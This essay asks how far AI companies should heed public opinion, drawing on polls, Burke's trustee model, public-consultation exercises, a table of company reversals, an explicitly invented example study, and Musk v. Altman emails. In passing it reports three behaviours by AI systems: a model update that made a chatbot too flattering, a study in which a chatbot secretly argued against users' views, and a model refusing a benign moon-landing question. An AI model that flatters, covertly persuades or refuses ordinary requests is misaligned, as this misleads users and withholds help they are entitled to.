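Insiders learn about new systems first, while outsiders depend on what a company chooses to show them. In November 2026 METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that test scores had been improving almost twice as fast as before, and that METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of this but had no decisive evidence. The published study was heavily redacted, so readers had even less evidence than METR did. But even insiders don't always know what their models are doing, as OpenAI found with the Hugging Face break-in and the April 2025 update that made its model too flattering.

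Insiders also have reasons to view AI favourably. Many own shares in their company, so they gain if people believe AI is powerful, and gain more if people also believe it is safe. Pew's survey of experts suggests that an employer might affect someone's opinion. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. People in industry may know of precautions that academics haven't seen, but the toxicologists divided in the same way over chemicals.

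Even insiders who own no shares in an AI company have chosen to work at one. People who think frontier AI is extremely dangerous, or that it is all hype, are unlikely to apply for a job building it. Those who join spend their days with colleagues who made the same choice and read much the same things. Agreement among 500 such people is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 500 people who reached the same conclusion independently.

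A warning that could hurt the speaker's own company deserves more weight than a reassurance, because the speaker has less to gain from it. One such warning is Hubinger's estimate of the risk of human extinction, which is far higher than most experts' estimates. Hubinger may know things that they don't, or may have absorbed the worries of colleagues, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the same evidence. Some critics suspect that such warnings also help to sell AI by making it sound powerful, though few products have attracted customers through warnings that they could kill people.

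Insiders disagree too much for a company to defer to them as a group. Even Zuckerberg and Meta's chief scientist were on opposite sides in July, and insiders disagree about more than catastrophe. Anthropic has begun to study whether its models might have interests that deserve moral concern, while Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous". In practice, the chief executive, who has the most at stake, usually chooses which insiders to believe.

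### How firm public opinion is

Most people know little about how AI works. Yam told Wiblin that when respondents were asked to describe AI's risks in their own words, a notable share mentioned the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it, so ignorance doesn't explain why the public wants regulation. If companies taught the public more about AI, they might face more demands for regulation.

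Poll results also depend on who answers and how the pollster asks. In Pew's February survey, 16% of adults expected AI to be good for society. Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute got 42% for a similar question about the United States. Most of the people on the Institute's public panel had taken part in earlier research, and they may be more interested in technology than other adults.

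Tiny probabilities are especially hard to poll, and the answers can vary too much to guide safety policy. After the 2022 tournament, the Institute asked college graduates how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million among those who answered with odds after seeing examples of rare events, such as a fatal lightning strike.

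Experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecast was 2116, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks. A company that ignores polls because their results change with the wording should treat expert forecasts with some of the same suspicion.

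If people's opinions are easy to change, a company that follows them may end up following whoever campaigned last. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people to test how far a chatbot could move opinion on an economic policy. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

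The small effect should reassure anyone who fears that AI companies could quietly turn the public in their favour. But it may be small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and the effect could be larger for a subject that comes up every day. The large effect is harder to interpret. It is sensible to change one's mind after hearing good arguments, and people who knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them could resist it. But a view that moves that far in one sitting can't have been very firm, and it may move back. Most people have never had a long argument about how fast AI should advance, so their answers to pollsters could shift a lot if they did.

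Concern about AI in Pew's surveys has hardly changed since 2023, despite advertising by AI companies and public warnings from their own staff. This suggests that public opinion on AI has not been easily swayed so far. People who are easily persuaded in an experiment, where they hear only one side, may be much harder to persuade when they hear both sides every week.

### Which risks are worth taking

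People can agree on a forecast and still want different policies. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults whether AI would ever have experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. The median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, close to the public's medians of 30% and 60%. But 41% of the public and only 17% of the researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system. Two-thirds of the public wanted regulation immediately, compared with 41% of researchers.

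Values are probably not the whole explanation, because the public was also more likely than the researchers to think that AI with feelings would be dangerous to humanity (59% against 46%). But the two groups nearly agreed about whether and when such AI would arrive, so the researchers can't claim that the public would change its mind if it understood the timetable.

Lundgren and Tallberg measured people's priorities more directly. They showed people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, put the government or companies in charge, and applied in one country or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect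 of either of the other features. The preference for safety held in six of the countries, but in China it was too weak to rule out chance.

Well-educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety, but less strongly than everyone else. AI companies recruit mostly from this group, so their staff may be more willing than the public to accept risk in return for progress, even if they read the evidence on AI perfectly.

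## Whether companies should follow public opinion, weigh it or try to change it

Forecasting better than the public wouldn't give an AI executive the right to choose risks for everyone else. Members of parliament have long had a similar problem, because they study questions that most voters haven't and then make decisions that voters have to live with.

### Delegates and trustees

In November 1774 Bristol elected two members of Parliament. One favoured letting voters give their representatives binding instructions, and the other, Edmund Burke, told voters he would not follow such instructions. In political science, a delegate is a representative who does what constituents want, and a trustee is one who uses their own judgement on constituents' behalf.

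In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke accepted that a member of Parliament should give voters' wishes "great weight" and always consider their opinions seriously. But he thought that making laws required reasoning, and that it was absurd for one group to hear the arguments while another, three hundred miles away, decided. He said a representative owed voters his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

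Much of Burke's view fits an AI company, because its staff have read the test results, while someone answering a poll has usually had a few seconds to think. But his view doesn't excuse executives who ignore polls, since a trustee has to listen before disagreeing.

The comparison fails because Burke and AI executives gain and lose power in different ways. Bristol's voters chose Burke and could get rid of him. By 1780 he had annoyed them so much that he clearly couldn't win again, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from a patron. The public can't vote Altman or Amodei out. Burke also promised to put his voters' interests before his own, whereas an executive with a large shareholding has a personal stake in most of the decisions at issue. And Burke had to persuade hundreds of other members, many of them opponents, before his judgement could become law, while a chief executive mostly has to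 persuade colleagues.

An AI company would make an even worse delegate. "Too fast" is a complaint that doesn't specify what the company should do, and a company with customers worldwide has no obvious constituency. If it followed American opinion, it would be ignoring Indians and Brazilians, whom its models also affect.

Executives who call themselves trustees are therefore claiming a power that nobody gave them. Their judgement may still be good, but they have a reason to accept outside checks that partly make up for the lack of an election, such as inspectors who can publish what they find or a regulator who can stop a release.

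### Reasons to give the public's view weight

Altman said in an autumn interview that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, answers that most people wouldn't make that trade and that nobody elected Altman to make it for them.

The argument about consent can't rule out every risk imposed on people who haven't agreed to it, because that would ban driving. Waiting imposes risks too. If AI could bring forward a cancer drug by a year, the patients who died during a year's delay wouldn't have agreed to the delay either. A poll can't supply consent, because a majority can't accept a danger on behalf of the people who reject it.

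But elected governments decide how much risk drivers and airlines may impose on others, while American law doesn't yet limit how dangerous a frontier model may be. The argument about consent is therefore stronger for AI than for cars, and strongest for irreversible disasters that would also hit people who never used AI.

People tolerate the authority of Toyota's unelected head because the law restrains the company and drivers can buy another car. Austin complains that AI companies face no such restraint. At the end of September, their leaders signed a voluntary White House agreement to regulate themselves, which was only "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which will coordinate safety tests before release and reports of accidents. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading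 companies as building a national structure to govern themselves. The new authority is modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A government agency supervises FINRA, but Austin points out that no agency will supervise the new authority.

This supports making companies accountable more than it supports making them follow polls. Even if an executive read every survey and followed most of them, the public still couldn't question or dismiss that executive.

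Companies also have a selfish reason to pay attention to public opinion, because opposition they ignore may lead to harsher laws, as the local votes against data centres show. But Austin reports that before the September agreement Trump threatened frontier companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. The federal government might therefore have punished a company for doing what most Americans want. A company that acted only out of prudence would pay most attention to whoever could hurt it most, which in 2026 was often not the public.

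### Reasons to resist it

The most common objection is that the public doesn't know enough. Better knowledge does seem to change some opinions. In the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans (Anthropic, 2026), about 6% used AI every day both at work and at home. These people trusted AI companies more than others did and were much less likely to want development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all Americans. Experience of AI may make people less eager for a slowdown, but it doesn't seem to make them want less oversight. Its effect on support for a slowdown is also uncertain, because these heavy users were mostly young, male and fond of new technology before they started using AI.

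Another objection is that following opinion rewards companies for looking safe. It is much easier for the public to see a chatbot refuse a dangerous request than to see whether the model behind it is protected from theft. A company that wanted approval would spend extra money on refusals, even if its engineers were more worried about theft. King's boycott research found that some companies similarly publicised their charitable gifts without changing the disputed policy.

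One answer is to give outsiders more information, so that a company's reputation depends on better evidence. If independent inspectors could examine a company's security and publish their findings, the company would have a reason to spend money on preventing theft. This would help only if people heard about the inspections and believed them, and it would make the company's reputation depend more on the inspectors' judgement than on the public's.

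Companies can also lose public goodwill by being candid about danger. In October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Gioino (2026, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*) treats Amodei's constant talk of a safety problem as the kind of marketing mistake that airlines learned to avoid. If a company cares only about goodwill and loses some every time it admits a danger, it will stop admitting dangers, and the public will know less about them.

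This is a serious drawback, but the complaints about Amodei's candour have come mostly from politicians, investors and commentators. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so they have little reason to resent an executive who agrees. The objection is therefore a better argument against chasing the approval of investors and officials than for ignoring voters.

The last objection is that the public should get its way through elected government. A law binds every company, so no company loses business to a less careful rival by obeying it. Legislators can also weigh AI safety against jobs, defence and medicine, which people answering a yes-or-no poll question aren't asked to do. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent testers check the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control,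 and that the government be able to block a model that failed.

Few companies have been so specific. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have asked for, and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. Government hasn't supplied clear rules either. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans wanted federal regulation immediately and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place, but neither has happened.

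"Leave it to government" is a good answer from a company that is trying to get an effective law passed, but a poor one from a company whose leaders pay for campaigns against such laws, because they are helping to prevent the government action they recommend. Until a law exists, someone at the company has to decide whether to release the next model.

In Anthropic's survey, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to decide how AI is developed and used, 20% trusted the federal government and 15% trusted AI companies. The public doesn't seem to be asking to make these decisions itself. People who want the public's view to count might start with its preference for experts who don't work for the companies.

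### Perception as evidence, as a limit and as a target

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "listening to the public" as a single activity. A company can use public perception as evidence about harms and values, as a limit on what it will do, or as a target to improve through advertising and careful wording. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of Americans worried about AI taking jobs. A company that treated this worry as evidence would find out which workers were losing their jobs to AI and publish the results. One that treated it as a limit might refuse to sell a product designed to replace whole departments. One that treated it as a target would run commercials saying AI will create new jobs.

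A company can follow public opinion without trying to change it, and Anthropic has come close to doing so over data centres. In a June essay, Amodei described hostility to them as "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". He treated the protests as evidence of those anxieties and called for wage insurance and tax incentives against layoffs, as well as for companies to absorb increases in electricity prices. Two months later, he rejected the idea of a cheerful advertising campaign to win over the public.

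The example also shows how executives can misread evidence. Residents who complain about noise and water may simply be worried about noise and water. An executive who decides that they are really anxious about the economy is choosing which of their worries to take seriously, and may choose one that is cheaper or more interesting to deal with. The best way to avoid this mistake is to ask the residents what worries them.

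Limits based on public disapproval are harder to justify. Suppose a company's researchers think a chatbot imitating a dead relative does no harm, but most people find it repugnant. The company could respect that feeling and not offer the product. But disapproval can't be enough by itself, since most Americans in the 1960s also disapproved of marriage between black and white people. A limit is easier to defend when the people who object would suffer the harm themselves and couldn't avoid it, which is true of a disaster caused by AI and much less true of a chatbot they needn't use.

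A company can try to change public opinion honestly, for example by correcting false beliefs about itself. Trying to change opinion becomes a problem when the company improves its publicity instead of fixing what people were complaining about.

### The argument over "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few partners access to its Mythos model, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Around the same time Amodei repeated a warning that AI might cause a "serious employment crisis". Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. In a podcast interview he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and offers to sell "a bomb shelter for $100 million", as Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports. He also suggested that some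 people in the industry use safety as an excuse to keep AI in a few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards releasing its models widely.

A warning that helps sales can still be true. Four months later OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra because of the same kind of hacking ability, which makes it hard to believe that Anthropic had invented the danger. Altman's point about concentrated power still holds, since whoever chooses the partners gains influence over them.

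Others in the industry thought the problem was poor communication. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI, Fortune reported in April. Paul Argenti, a reputation expert at Dartmouth College, told Axios that the first company to understand how to shape its message would win. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, mocks executives for thinking that a little feel-good publicity can end the public's hatred of AI.

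The quarrel peaked in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast and on X that Amodei's warnings had fed the American backlash against AI, especially against data centres. Baker thought that someone about to run one of the world's most important public companies should try to be a more positive advocate for the industry, according to *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (Сизов, 2026).

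Amodei replied on X on 15 August, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes at length. He agreed that the public's negative view of AI is a big problem, but blamed "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of always looking for a new way to cheat them. He thought a "glitzy marketing campaign" wouldn't change that, and that most people now find claims that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He considered the failure to deliver such benefits the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, adds that Amodei promised to be honest about risks in the meantime, and thought this at least as good for public trust as ignoring them.

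The polls fit Amodei's account better than Baker's. Americans' concern about AI jumped in the first months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had heard of Amodei, and has barely moved since. People in Anthropic's survey also worried more about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue", the danger safety researchers talk about most. The evidence on jobs is less clear, because Amodei has warned loudly about job losses and they were the top fear in every state. But by 2023, two years before his best-known warning, most Britons already expected AI and robotics to destroy more jobs than they created.

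Amodei's explanation is only partly right. Americans distrusted most of the institutions that Anthropic asked about, but they trusted AI companies least of all, and they trusted independent experts more than twice as much as any government. Long-standing, general distrust can't explain why AI companies came last. A cure for cancer would probably help, since 48% of respondents put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, but it would do less for an office worker who expects to lose a job. When Anthropic asked what would make AI benefit humanity, the most popular answer, at 47%, was making companies legally liable for harm. Companies could support that now.

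Some critics think the warnings are dishonest. Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, accuses Altman and Amodei of using apocalyptic talk as hype, in effect telling investors that the technology is frighteningly powerful and needs more of their money. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

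Alexander gives good evidence against the idea that companies made up the danger to attract customers, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people who believe their product might kill everyone shouldn't be building it. A forum post, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, claims that this contradiction is ruining the message. According to the post, ordinary people think "it might kill everyone" obviously leads to "shut it down", so they "smell a rat" when a chief executive says only the first part. Commenters replied that there are many reasonable policies between a ban and cheering the companies on. They are right, but people who hear two sentences from Amodei on the news won't hear about those policies.

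The investor David Sacks also criticised Amodei, but from the opposite side, saying that he wanted "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

Amodei hasn't entirely given up managing impressions either. Ma notes that he and Altman both softened what they said about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares, with Amodei now describing AI as multiplying workers' output. They may have changed their minds, but Amodei's promise of honesty would be easier to believe if he had repeated his unwelcome forecast about jobs even when it might hurt the share sale.

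### How companies have asked the public

A company that wants to use public opinion as evidence can do more than read other people's polls. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to choose between possible answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they produced a second constitution from the public's suggestions:

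1. They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. The researchers supplied 21 statements about how an AI should behave, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants voted on these and on one another's statements, and could add their own after voting on 30. They cast 38,252 votes.
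3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they couldn't train a model to do, which left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of voting, and the researchers kept the statements that both groups liked.

To find those statements, they multiplied the share of each group that was likely to agree:

**Consensus score = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)**

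The cut-off for including a statement was about 0.72. A statement that 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed with scored 0.77 and was included, while one with 99% and 60% support scored 0.59 and was left out. The method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes the subjects on which people disagree most.

A thousand ordinary people wrote a constitution about as good as Anthropic's. It shared about half its ideas with the company's but put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested and did equally well at mathematics and language, although human raters found Anthropic's version slightly more harmless. The public's model also gave a better answer when someone asked whether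 the moon landing was faked. It explained why the landing was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer.

The nonprofit CIP believed this experiment might be one of the first times members of the public had deliberately shaped a large language model as a group. It had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. Nolan (2026) reported that in January 2026 Anthropic moved from simple lists of principles to a document that explains to Claude why it should behave in certain ways.

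In 2023, OpenAI began paying outside teams to design ways of consulting the public. It published its own largest test, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its AI should behave.

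People agreed with that model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mostly over politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The figure is probably weaker evidence that people agree with the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the document.

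OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In deciding, they considered questions that participants hadn't been asked about, such as whether looser rules would let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. This is very close to what Burke offered Bristol, a respectful hearing followed by the representative's own decision. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also admitted that changes to its most important rules were the least likely to be adopted. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in the method.

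Meta has preferred discussion to voting. With Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, it has brought together representative groups of people to discuss difficult choices before giving their views. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes a forum on how chatbots should treat people. A later forum, described in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, also involved Microsoft and four other companies. Its participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wanted to give final approval when money or health was at stake.

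| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | An experimental model, and one principle added to Claude's constitution |
| Meta forum, published 2024 | Over 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should treat people | Published findings |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which answers a chatbot should give | Some changes to the Model Spec |
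| Industry forum, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Limits on AI agents | Published findings |
| Anthropic Public Record, late 2025 | 51,993 Americans | Hopes, fears and who should decide | Published findings |

None of these exercises is known to have changed how fast a company trained its models, when it released one or whom it sold to. Most of them didn't cover those decisions. They covered how a finished product should behave, where a company can make concessions without losing much or revealing anything to competitors. The Anthropic Public Record came closest to covering the larger decisions. When respondents chose the three best ways to make AI benefit humanity, 44% included putting safety before growth and 27% included slowing development. Anthropic mentioned some policy proposals that it considered relevant, but it didn't mention any decision of its own that the answers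 had changed.

A company would find it hard to consult a thousand people about a secret model that a rival may match within weeks. But it could ask people in advance about general rules, such as how dangerous a model would have to be before the company held it back, or which customers it should refuse.

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, go much further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They want the pace of frontier AI to be decided by a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a puzzle in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter would rather share the stag and leaves only for fear that the others will leave first.

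On this view, companies and countries would slow down if they could be sure their rivals were doing the same. Evaluators whom the companies bring in and who use the companies' own definitions of danger can't give a rival government that assurance. Landemore and Tang hope that an independent assembly could. An assembly would also meet the objection that the public is uninformed, because the assembly's members would hear the evidence before deciding. But it has no inspectors or police of its own, so companies and governments would have to agree beforehand to do what it decided. A government that wants to win the race has little reason to agree to that.

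## What evidence would show how much public perception matters

Consultations about how a chatbot should behave provide little evidence about whether public perception influences larger decisions. Researchers would need cases where the public and insiders wanted different things, or where only one group was paying attention.

### What each view predicts

If public perception determines companies' decisions, we would expect them to concede more when the outcry is larger, even if their staff are content and no regulator has taken an interest. We would also expect them to withdraw those concessions once people stop caring. If insiders' judgement determines the decisions, we would expect companies to change course when their tests turn up something alarming or their staff object, even if nobody outside knows, and to put up with heavy criticism that their own people think is mistaken.

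Both views predict that a company will back down when everyone objects and carry on when nobody does, so those cases can't show which view is right. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o is more informative, because users were angry but there was no known revolt by staff or threat from a regulator. OpenAI also removed the model again six months later, when most of the anger had passed. Google's 2025 decision to drop its pledge against AI weapons looks similar but fits either view, since by then its employees had lost bargaining power as well as public attention.

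Regulators don't always act because of public pressure, so a study would have to record what prompted them. An attorney general who sues because voters are furious is passing on that pressure, but one who acts on a legal argument from a few specialists mostly isn't.

### Four obstacles

Famous reversals make a poor sample, because people often remember a campaign only because it won. Suppose campaigners make 1,000 demands of companies in a year and newspapers cover 50 of them. Companies meet 20 of those 50 and none of the rest. Someone who relied on the newspapers would find a success rate of 40%, when the true rate was 2%. Brayden King's boycott studies avoid only part of this problem, since they include failed campaigns but not those that newspapers ignored.

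When companies anticipate public reaction, as Google did when it held back its chatbots before 2022, the public's influence looks weaker than it is. A company that always foresaw and avoided public anger would be the most influenced by the public, but it would never make a concession, so the public would seem to have no influence on it.

An accident can also alarm the public and insiders at once. If an AI system caused a blackout, voters and engineers would probably both demand changes, so the company's response wouldn't show which group had influenced it. The timing of a response helps only when one group found out first. OpenAI halted its risky research runs as soon as it learned of the Hugging Face break-in, apparently before the public knew, which suggests that insiders' judgement drove the decision. By September, after weeks of headlines, the timing of its decisions was much less useful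 as evidence.

Finally, companies help to create the public opinion they later give as a reason for acting. An executive who spends a year warning about AI and then slows development because of "public concern" may be responding partly to their own warnings. Companies also worry about how rivals will shape public opinion. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Elon Musk in May 2016 that Google's policy staff wanted to talk. They apparently feared that OpenAI would "build a public narrative" against keeping AI code secret. Researchers can partly account for companies' influence by measuring opinion before a campaign starts.

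### Ten decisions compared

These ten decisions include Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, because a list of only reversals would exaggerate how well pressure works.

| Decision | Who objected | Time to change | What the company gave up | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 staff | A few months | A small contract and, until 2025, work on AI weapons | Staff |
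| OpenAI reinstates Altman, 2023 | Over 700 staff, Microsoft | 5 days | The board's decision and most of its members | Staff, investors |
| OpenAI withdraws a flattering update, April 2025 | Users, and some testers before launch | 3 to 4 days | One update | Users, internal findings |
| OpenAI keeps its nonprofit in control, May 2025 | Former staff, charities, Musk, two attorneys general | Over 4 months | Part of its plan, though investors got unlimited returns | Regulators |
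| OpenAI restores GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users | Days | Little: six months of paid access | Users |
| X restricts Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Victims, the wider public, governments | 2 to 3 weeks | Some features, and more of them where the law required it | Regulators, public |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | The Pentagon | No change | Nothing on its two limits | Executives' convictions |
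| OpenAI amends its Pentagon contract, March 2026 | Users, staff | 3 days | Little: it kept the contract | Users, staff |
| OpenAI halts risky research runs, July 2026 | No public campaign | At once | Some research, temporarily | Internal findings |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, late 2026 | Critics of the whole industry | Unclear | At least six weeks | Executives' judgement, public attention |

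The return of GPT-4o is the only case in which users were the sole known objectors, and OpenAI gave up little by restoring the model. Staff won the largest reversal, Altman's return. Testimony in Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI supports that reading. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said the board reversed course once staff began to side with him and Microsoft worked to bring him back, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

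The table can't show how often public pressure works, because the cases aren't a random sample and mostly leave out decisions that attracted no attention. Six of the ten decisions were OpenAI's, so any pattern may be specific to that company. An explanation that fits the facts may also be wrong. For instance, OpenAI might have tightened its Pentagon contract without any protest if its lawyers had reread the first version and disliked it.

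### An invented study of 100 decisions

In a better study, researchers would choose the cases before anyone knew how they would end. They could list every model release, large contract and policy change that several companies announced in a year. For each, they would record whether most of the public objected, whether most staff objected, and whether the company reversed the decision within six months. The results below are invented.

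| | Staff opposed | Staff did not oppose | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opposed | 24 of 40 reversed (60%) | 1 of 10 reversed (10%) | 25 of 50 reversed (50%) |
| Public did not oppose | 5 of 10 reversed (50%) | 2 of 40 reversed (5%) | 7 of 50 reversed (14%) |

Without taking staff into account, the public seems powerful, because companies reversed half the decisions it opposed and far fewer of the others:

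**Apparent effect of public opposition = 50% − 14% = 36 percentage points**

But staff opposed 40 of the 50 decisions that the public opposed, and only 10 of the other 50. A fairer comparison looks at decisions on which staff took the same position. Where staff objected, public opposition raised the reversal rate from 50% to 60%. Where they didn't, it raised the rate from 5% to 10%. Staff objected to exactly half of the decisions, so the two differences count equally:

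**Effect after allowing for staff = (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5 percentage points**

On these figures, most of the influence that seemed to come from the public came from staff. Staff opposition raised the reversal rate by 50 percentage points when the public also objected and by 45 when it didn't.

That conclusion would be wrong if the public had caused the staff to object, which could happen because engineers read the news and their friends ask them about it. Suppose that in 20 of the 40 cases where both groups objected, staff had been content until the outcry embarrassed them, and that companies reversed 12 of those 20. The researchers should then count these as decisions that staff had at first accepted. Public opposition would then have raised the reversal rate from 5% to 43% (13 of 30) among decisions that staff at first accepted, and from 50% to 60% among those they opposed from the start.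 The average increase, weighted by the 70 decisions of the first kind and the 30 of the second, is about 30 percentage points.

The same 100 decisions can therefore give an estimate of 36, 7.5 or 30 points, depending on what the researchers know about the staff. They would need to record whether and when each group first objected. They would also need a bigger sample, because only ten of these decisions drew objections from the public alone, and one more reversal among those ten would raise the 7.5 points to 12.5. Even a sample of thousands would miss plans that a company abandoned before announcing them.

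### Private messages from the Musk trial

Internal documents can reveal some of those abandoned plans. Musk sued Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the lawsuit made hundreds of pages of private messages public. The messages contain direct evidence of how much OpenAI's leaders cared about their reputation. After a three-week trial in spring 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict didn't settle that question.

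OpenAI's founders wanted the public's approval, but they wanted researchers' approval more. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a November 2015 exchange about how to announce the new laboratory. Brockman thought appealing to the researchers they hoped to hire was most important. Musk preferred to appeal more to the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed", and to give recruits a longer version. He also wanted to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google. But about two weeks later, he wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

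Recruitment influenced what OpenAI published, too. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led its research, wrote that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building powerful AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed. OpenAI didn't completely hide this plan. Two months later, Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine saying that giving away all its research might not always be best.

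OpenAI still had to pay people well despite its good reputation. The day after its launch, it raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers. Two years later Brockman wrote that the company was losing people almost entirely over pay. Musk was also competing for its staff. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a lawyer questioning him about helping to recruit the scientist Andrej Karpathy to Tesla while he sat on OpenAI's board.

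The best example of anticipation is the decision to drop a plan to raise money through an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created digital currency. On 21 January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about the plan, and that he would consult the rest of the staff. Ten days later Musk refused to support it because he expected "a massive loss of credibility". Brockman replied that their own thinking had developed the same way, and by late March they had given up the idea, before the public had a chance to object. But the safety team had raised its concerns before Musk mentioned credibility, and even the private emails don't establish which worry was decisive.

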